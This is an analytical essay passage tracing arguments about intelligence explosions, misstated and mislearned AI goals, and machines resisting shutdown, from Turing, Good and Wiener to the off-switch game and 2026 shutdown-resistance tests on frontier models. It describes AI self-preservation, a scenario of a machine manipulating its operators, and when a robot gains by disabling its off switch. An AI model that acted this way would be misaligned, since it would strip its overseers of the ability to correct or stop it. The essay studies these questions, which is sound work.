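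Turing expected machines to take control because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He ended by saying this would happen "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the passage but stops just before this acknowledgement of Butler.

The reference shows that Turing knew of Butler's novel, but his argument differs from Butler's. The professor in *Erewhon* blames rivalry between people, while Turing relies on machines that learn quickly and never die. Turing's closing passage is not yet the intelligence explosion argument, because the machines in it do not design their successors.

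In 1959, Good wrote that the explosion "will clearly occur" and that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

His 1965 paper restated all this as a deduction. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. By 1970 he was warning that being ready to cut the power would not be enough.

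The LessWrong post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* presents the argument for an intelligence explosion before questioning it. If people can build a machine that designs better than they do, that machine should be able to design one better than itself, and the next machine can do the same. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the second machine improves on the first by half of the first machine's ability, the third improves on the second by a quarter of that original ability, the fourth by an eighth, and so on. The improvements then continue forever, but no machine becomes twice as able as the first.

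### What Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom added

Von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid. As Burden and colleagues recount, the word caught on only after Vinge's 1993 essay, which took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. Vinge was gloomier than Good and wrote of the possible "physical extinction of the human race". He also argued that people could not simply lock such a machine up. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have about a year to think for every half-minute of theirs, and it could eventually come up with helpful advice that would also set it free.

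Kurzweil also expected the singularity, which he put in 2045, but he was far more confident than Vinge that people would keep control. The astronomer Martin Rees doubted the whole idea and compared it to the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom", in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

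The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

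Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He pointed to "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an improved AI designer does the next round of designing itself. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept, and he saw no reason why AI systems should build up a greater advantage than human teams with good tools.

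Their debate separated two possibilities that Good had not distinguished. AI might speed up research everywhere, so that many firms advance together, or a single project might leave everyone else behind. A single machine's aims become decisive only if one project gets far ahead. Hanson thought this unlikely because information leaks to rivals. He argued that rivals copied farming and industrial methods, so the pioneers of those changes did not pull as far ahead as the winners of earlier ones.

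Bostrom's 2014 book stated the disagreement as a ratio. The speed at which a system's intelligence rises equals the design effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). Effort covers the skill of the designers as well as their number, and it includes the system's own work once the system can contribute. If effort doubles and difficulty stays the same, progress becomes twice as fast. If difficulty also doubles, the speed does not change, and if difficulty triples, progress slows down.

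Bostrom kept Good's loop and added a way to describe what could stop it. Hanson's argument that progress takes thousands of small insights is a reason to expect that improving the machines will be difficult, while Yudkowsky's argument about recursivity is a reason to expect the effort applied to improving them to rise sharply. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares discusses the explosion only briefly.

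### The missing number

A simple growth model shows what the verbal argument leaves open. Let *I* be machine ability, measured so that it equals 1 at the start, and let it grow according to

dI/dt = c·Iᵏ

where *t* is time in years and *c* sets the speed at the start. The exponent *k* measures how strongly ability feeds back into the speed of improvement, so that 1% more ability makes improvement about *k*% faster. In Bostrom's terms, if effort rises in proportion to ability, difficulty grows as the square root of ability when *k* is 0.5. It stays constant when *k* is 1, and it falls when *k* is 1.5. If *c* is 0.5 a year, the solutions are:

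- for k = 0.5, I = (1 + t/4)²
- for k = 1, I = e^(t/2)
- for k = 1.5, I = 1/(1 − t/4)²

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | without limit |

Good's premises fit all three columns, since better machines produce better machines in each. But the premises imply only that *k* is greater than 0. For the percentage growth rate to keep rising, *k* must be greater than 1, and nothing in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it is. Good writes "clearly" and "unquestionably" but gives no argument about the size of *k*.

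The columns also differ by less than 15% after the first year. Nobody can measure machine ability very precisely, so early observers could hardly tell which column described their situation.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) make the same criticism of Good, that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something outside the loop slows it down. Their condition for a "self-sustaining acceleration" corresponds to *k* above 1, and they calculate the number from two effects. The first, found in any field, is that past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The second, in AI, is that better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems can then help to find better algorithms.

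No real machine becomes infinitely able, so the last entry in the table means only that the equation no longer describes anything real. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that even approaching such a vertical line is harder than recent models inspired by economics suggest, because the generation time, the time for one trip around the loop, must shrink rapidly towards zero. He also points to an overlooked class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical.

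The table's last column shows the problem. Ability first doubles after about 14 months, and each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the twentieth would have to take about 14 hours. If every doubling needs a new generation of machines, and each generation takes at least a month to train and test, growth can't keep to this schedule after the eighth doubling. From then on, ability would double once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth but would still multiply ability about 4,000 times in a year. Ord's point is therefore strong against a literal singularity but much weaker against the fear that machines might improve too fast for people to keep up.

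### Harder ideas, slow experiments

The oldest objection to premise 3 is that discoveries get harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which the equivalent of *k* is well below 1, so steady progress has taken ever more research. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 if they leave out AI's own help with the research. But the explosion argument depends on that help. Tractors don't help design better tractors, so the history of farm machinery can't settle what happens when the product itself does research.

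Progress can speed up even if each step takes more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that this happens when enough contributors work in parallel and share their results, as printing and digital networks have helped people to do. The Interconnects newsletter post *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to AI development, but that friction will grow too. The more agents and computing power a company uses on a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated, so progress should be closer to linear than exponential.

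Premise 4 fails if one stage of research can't speed up. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.98 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of models used only 10%. Another study they cite examined how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but its results were inconclusive.

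Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. If most do, automated researchers could produce many good designs and still have to wait for the chips to use them. Chips need power stations, money and planning permission. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

Part of the reply is that more capable AI systems earn more revenue, which companies can spend on the chips and data the systems lack. This adds a feedback loop that runs through the economy as well as through research. Companies already do this, though building data centres is slower than improving software.

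A different reply is that AI progress could speed up even without a runaway loop. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, reports a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. The calculation assumes fully automated AI research, no extra chips, and feedback at 0.7 on a scale where anything above 1 means a runaway loop. The model still produces 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year. That figure depends on its author's guesses about the other inputs, but the logic is right, because in the growth model *c* can be large even if *k* is small. Showing that *k* is below 1 would therefore refute Good's "unquestionably", but it wouldn't show that people will have time to adjust.

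Premise 5 has had less attention. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI systems could become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at messier work. An explosion of that kind could transform mathematics and programming but leave machines poor at politics or running a business. They also think a narrow system could discover methods that quickly make it broad.

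### What the measurements show

Since 2025, researchers have been able to study the loop in operation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and that such a system is not inevitable. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has also collected evidence, as has OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues bring together these results:

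| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Effect of early-2025 AI tools on experienced open-source programmers | Productivity fell |
| METR, May 2026 | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times higher |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Staff's own estimates of their productivity with its models | About 4 times higher |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to spring 2026 | About 8 times higher |
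| Anthropic, 2026 | How often its models made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, against 50% for its 2025 models |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Share of research computing power used by AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months |

The trend is upward, but none of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Two rest on people's impressions of their own work. Lines of code are a poor guide because AI can easily write more code than a task needs. OpenAI's figure shows how much the company uses its coding agents, and presumably values them, but not what they have discovered. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell these systems, and outsiders can't check it against internal records.

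In tests, recent AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, where the aim is to make a program run faster or score higher. They still fail most complex debugging problems.

People also disagree about what the figures would have to show for "recursive self-improvement" to have begun. Yudkowsky popularised the term and may have coined it. A METR note (2026) by two of the nine economists reports that some people now use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous improvement or for growth faster than exponential. So two people can disagree about whether it has begun while agreeing on all the facts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends keeping evidence that AI assists research separate from evidence of a reliable, sustained and largely autonomous process. All the results in the table are evidence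 that AI assists research.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to estimate whether the loop can yet sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark tests. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has been tripling every year, so that the same ability takes a third of the computing power. Research inputs such as staff and computing power have also been tripling.
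2. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
3. If AI is to replace the growth in other inputs, those seven points must themselves roughly triple the research effort. The authors put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity per point.

They then compared this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is right, each point added roughly 9%. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

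The 9% is probably too high, because the authors think the staff overestimated their gain and because engineering is only one part of research. But it also averages more than a year of progress, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones.

The threshold is no more certain. One estimate the authors cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the observed 9% would be enough. But the recent surge in computing power for coding agents means that research inputs have been growing faster than the authors assumed, so each unit of input has achieved less and the threshold should be higher.

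METR's note presents the calculation as a "very loose" first draft and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

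Better data would narrow the range. The nine economists found no public figures on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI researchers, and no experiment that measures how much a slightly more capable model helps research. They suggest that companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

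## Machines given the wrong purpose and machines that resist being switched off

After an intelligence explosion, much would depend on the machines' aims. According to one often repeated argument, powerful machines will do great harm because they will pursue exactly the purpose people gave them, and that purpose will leave out something people care about. A companion argument is that people might be unable to stop the harm because almost any purpose gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Neither argument depends on machines hating people, as the robots in *R.U.R.* do, or on firms and states racing each other.

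### Wiener's fables and the bottle factory

Wiener made the wrong-purpose argument in *Science* in 1960, largely by retelling stories about magic. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener thought many such tales rest on the assumption that magic is literal-minded, and he expected similar trouble from machines.

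Wiener's next example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its programmers have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from the country's goals, the machine may win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival.

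Speed makes such mistakes harder to correct. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient can't stand up. The operator may likewise have a working off switch but not know until too late that it is time to use it. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

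Wiener had been saying this for more than ten years. The newsletter Pessimists Archive describes an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the editor turned down. In it he predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". His book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, compared a learning machine to a djinnee, or genie, that need not decide as its owner would have.

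### Samuel's reply and its successors

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal on September 16, 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Samuel had written IBM's checkers program, and Wiener had used such programs as evidence that machines escape their makers' full control, since they could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

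Samuel answered that "a machine is not a genie", in extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

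Wiener had opened his article by describing this view, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and had urged readers to reject it entirely. Samuel's checkers program supports the view poorly. Samuel had put in the rules of the game and a method of learning, but not the particular judgements the program used to beat him. He could fairly reply that the method was his and that the program's only goal was always to win at checkers.

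Samuel's refutation doesn't apply to the bottle factory, because the owner ordered it to make as many bottles as possible and it did. Wiener's fables are about this kind of machine, which has no will of its own and does just what its programmer specified. Samuel had a good answer to anyone who expected machines to develop their own ambitions, but the wrong-purpose argument doesn't depend on machines having any.

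Samuel stood by his position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged those fears largely unjustified. But he also endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that machines were dangerous because they gave material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". A badly chosen purpose is one such shortcoming, so on that point the two men were closer than their tone suggests. Samuel's lasting complaint was that people who gave warnings like Wiener's blamed the computer for human failings.

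The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has more recently made the same reply in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for a collection inspired by *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is Samuel's claim that machines have no will. Pinker also argues, as *the selfish machine* does, that people project onto machines their own taste for dominance, which comes from natural selection.

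Pinker also disputes the wrong-purpose argument. He considers an AI system that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town because its instructions didn't mention the residents. He calls such stories "self-refuting" because they require people to be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require the AI to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. In his view, the ability to balance conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could not build an intelligent system and forget to include it.

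Pinker's two points are hard to reconcile. If wanting is separate from being smart, an AI could understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they had specified. Tax lawyers do something similar when they see the purpose of a law and use the loophole anyway. Bostrom made the same separation in a 2012 paper, calling it the "orthogonality thesis", but drew the opposite lesson. If almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, making a machine more intelligent does not by itself make its goal more decent.

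Pinker's point about testing is better. Engineers test their systems, and they would not put one in charge of a real dam if it had flooded a town in simulation. The danger remains only if the tests differ from real use in some way that matters, or if the developers are in too much of a hurry to run them properly. Both things happen with ordinary software, but its developers can usually fix the fault and try again.

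### From household robots to paperclips

Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, a story about literal-minded machines, appeared in 1947, two years before Wiener's rejected newspaper draft. Its robots are ordered to guard people from harm, without limit, and because most enjoyable activities carry some risk, they interfere with everything. *AI Risk & Opportunity* recounts that they lobotomise people who resist. The robots must also obey people, but their orders don't specify what to do when someone's wish would expose that person to harm. Wiener doesn't mention Williamson in his article, but he cites Jacobs and the *Arabian Nights*, which would have been enough to give him the idea.

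Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose a purpose that sounds harmless. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits him with the suggestion that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The harm comes from how the program pursues the proof, because it needs computing power and there is no obvious point at which it would have enough. Bostrom also uses the example in *Superintelligence*, where the machine converts the solar system into computers.

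The best-known version is the paperclip example. Who first used it is disputed, but Bostrom included it in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom used the example to make an argument about goals, though critics often treat it as a forecast of a silly industrial accident. He argued that a very intelligent machine could have a goal that no person would respect. It could destroy people without any ill will, because they are in its way and contain atoms it can use. If its goal had no stopping point, pursuing it would leave no resources for anyone else.

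Bostrom argued in 2014 that asking a machine for exactly one million paperclips, rather than as many as possible, might not solve the problem. The machine could never be completely certain that it had made a million, so it would always have some reason to use more resources on checking. His argument applies only to a machine that tries to maximize its chance of success. One that stopped once it was 99% sure would leave most of the world alone, but its makers would have to specify that rule correctly too.

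Bostrom's paperclip machine repeats Wiener's example of the bottle factory, but with a far more powerful machine. In both, someone orders as much as possible of a cheap product and forgets to say when to stop. The factory's owner loses his business, whereas the paperclip machine's owner loses everything, because the machine is too capable for anyone to stop. Human extinction follows only if machines become superintelligent, so Bostrom also has to argue for an intelligence explosion or a slower route to superintelligence.

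In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because that included his food. Russell criticizes the usual way of designing AI, in which people choose a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as effectively as it can. A slightly wrong objective leads to only slight errors in a weak machine, but a strong machine finds ways to meet it that its designers never thought to rule out.

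Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose people put into a machine, so the argument clearly passed from Wiener to him. But he changed the remedy. Wiener told people to be quite sure they were asking for the right thing. Russell thinks they can't be, because human preferences are too many and too hard to put into words. He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

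### Misstated and mislearned purposes

In each of these examples, someone states a purpose and the machine adopts it. Developers of current AI systems instead train a large network of numerical settings, adjusting them repeatedly until the system's behaviour scores well. Training rewards the behaviour, and several different aims could produce the same behaviour during training.

A machine can therefore end up with the wrong purpose in two ways. Its purpose is *misstated* when it pursues what its makers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing. Its purpose is *mislearned* when training produces a system that pursues something other than what they asked for, even if they asked for the right thing.

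Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a mislearned purpose in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same score in every training game, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. The researchers had stated the purpose correctly, so rereading it would not have revealed the mistake.

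Under the "because" rule, these are separate arguments. Language models have made the misstated version less convincing for everyday requests. A chatbot asked to plan for making as many bottles as possible will probably raise the question of who will buy them. Pinker is right that a system that understands a great deal about the world usually also understands what people mean. But the mislearned version is about what a system pursues, and a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else.

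Samuel's reply also becomes weaker. Engineers supply the training examples and the learning method, but they can't tell from either which aim the machine will learn. Wiener came close to this point when he wrote that automatic programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. But his checkers machine kept the purpose its programmer had given it, which was to win. The argument about mislearned aims is therefore newer than Wiener's.

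Even the paperclip example can be read both ways. Most people tell it as a story about a factory given a foolish order. Yudkowsky has said he meant it as a story about an AI that learns the wrong aim in training, one that nobody asked for and that is as pointless as making paperclips.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

If a machine turns out to have the wrong purpose, the natural response is to turn it off. In a 1951 radio talk, a different one from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that humanity should still feel greatly humbled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this passage.

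In 1970, Good gave a detailed reason to doubt that people could switch off an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints. The machine could influence the people in charge of the switch. It might recommend who should operate it, advise that they be well paid, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and imprisoned or executed if necessary. Good concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines, just as they should with politicians.

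Pinker also argues that even an AI with a will to power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it, and that it would need them to give it control of large parts of the engineered world. In Good's scenario, the machine gets this cooperation by giving advice that suits the people who take it. The operators aren't fools, and each of them is better paid than before. The two writers disagree about how far people would go along with such a machine, and neither offers evidence on this.

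Good described how a machine might avoid being switched off, but he said little about why it would try. Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) contains a partial answer. Its intelligent computer worm begins to protect itself and gather resources, and it fakes its death so it can grow in secret.

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, turned the idea into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful, because a robot that is off wins no games. It would resist even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival. Russell has made the point more briefly by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

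Omohundro's argument also replies to the common objection that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 article for this objection, about the views of Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI expert. Omohundro argues that nobody has to program self-preservation in, because the task itself gives the AI a reason to resist. Samuel's 1960 refutation leaves room for this, since he allowed machines "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's own, and staying switched on would be one of them.

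Bostrom generalised the claim in 2012 to instrumental goals of every kind. His 2014 list includes staying in existence, acquiring resources, improving one's own intelligence and keeping one's present goals. The last of these connects the switch-off argument with the wrong-purpose argument. A machine built to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from correcting its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips with a better one. If machines had no reason to protect their goals, engineers could repair a wrong purpose like any other fault.

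In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) grants that staying on helps with a great many goals considered one at a time. But he argues that an agent may have several goals at once, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on how it weighs those goals. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks.

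Thorstad adds that an argument about existential risk has to cover the case where the agent's own actions are about to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, including any that involve human welfare. So anyone who relies on the argument must show that staying on is useful to the agent, and also that the agent cares little about what the catastrophe would destroy or has other goals that matter more to it.

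He is right that "almost any goal will do" is too hasty. His objection is strongest against examples such as the chess robot, which has only one goal. It is weaker against the version in which the machine mislearns its goals, because its makers don't know whether those goals include respect for people or how much weight that respect carries. The missing premise is then a factual claim about particular systems, which neither side has established.

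Mathematical versions of the argument make its assumptions explicit. Thorstad discusses a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that may be able to affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If developers could train an agent to be averse to tampering itself, the theorem would not apply.

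### The off-switch game

In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for a way to alter a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that such a machine at best becomes indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. They instead assumed a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a human but which is uncertain what that is.

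In their game, the robot has a proposed action and three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, tell the human its plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and the robot doesn't. The options are then worth, on average:

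- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the human's decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best, because the human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, even though it estimates the action is probably good. If the human presses the switch, the robot avoids a loss of 10.

Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

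| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

The robot does better to wait for the human only if the human errs less than 40% of the time, because 40% is the robot's chance of doing harm if it acts without waiting. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the decision should go to the human or the robot, whichever is wrong less often.

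This makes a confident robot hard to correct. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should leave the switch alone only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and does worse by waiting for one who makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general results. If the human always chooses rightly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. They model mistakes more realistically than the table does, by assuming that people err mostly when little is at stake. They also give a case in which the robot ought to ignore the human. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

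Omohundro argued that machines would resist being switched off unless their designers took care, while LeCun argued that they wouldn't unless someone programmed them to. The mathematics of the game added conditions to these general claims. A robot has a reason to disable its switch if it is sure of its goal and thinks the human might make a mistake. It has a reason to protect the switch if it is unsure of its goal and the human is well informed. The verbal argument had not suggested that doubt could make a machine safer, or indicated how much doubt would be enough.

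The result also depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about the action's value. In most planning problems, a machine can ignore its uncertainty about an action's value and use the average, which here is 2. That is a mistake when the person who controls the switch knows the value. If lightning controlled the switch instead and struck half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

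However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Thorstad complains more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Wiener had earlier put the conflict in moral terms, writing that people wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together.

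The game assumes that the robot is already trying to do what is good for the human, which leaves a large part of the problem unaddressed. A robot that valued only bottles would gain nothing by waiting, since the human might stop the bottles and could offer nothing in return. The game therefore shows what follows if designers give a machine the right kind of aim, but not how to do so. "The Off-Switch Game" also points out that the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could find out for itself whether the action was good might disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide, which in the example would earn it the full 6.

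Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, and calls the distributions used in the original paper typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the human send messages that may be costly or imperfect, and again find that a machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps. The AI in this game asks because of rewards it has learned rather than doubt its designers built in. This is closer to how developers train AI systems, and it brings back the worry that a machine will learn the wrong purpose.

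### A shutdown test and two ways to read it

Researchers can now test the switch-off argument on real systems. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) gave language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

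Thorstad summarises the results for thirteen leading models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. Schlatter et al. were surprised that models obeyed shutdown instructions less often in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

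Live Science wrote in *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* that AI models might be developing a "survival drive". The title of the published paper points instead to the models' unfinished task.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by a Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, gives a rival account. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in this test showed a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the team made clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that the team also eliminated it in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which the models could do simply by asking for the next problem.

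This is good evidence against a survival drive, but it doesn't count against Omohundro's argument. His chess robot has no survival drive either, and resists being switched off because it has a game to win. A model that gets round a shutdown script to finish its mathematics problems is doing what Russell's coffee robot would do. Nobody has shown the more general tendency that the popular books warn about, a preference for staying on that persists from one task to the next. Researchers could test for it by threatening to shut down models that have already finished their work.

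Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. He doesn't think the test shows much more than that, because it covered one kind of task, no serious harm was at stake, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that continued after models were plainly told to allow shutdown. These are fair reasons to be cautious about predicting catastrophes from the test. But they don't change the awkward fact that, without that instruction, the three most capable models resisted most often. All three date from 2025, and their successors may behave better or worse.

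The explanation that the instructions were unclear is close to what Samuel said in 1960. The models did what people had told them to do, which was to solve the problems. Wiener would have readily accepted this, since he was writing about instructions that leave out what people really want. Unlike the owner of the bottle factory, however, the researchers saw each failure at once, reworded the instruction and ran the test again.

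## How much of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" was new

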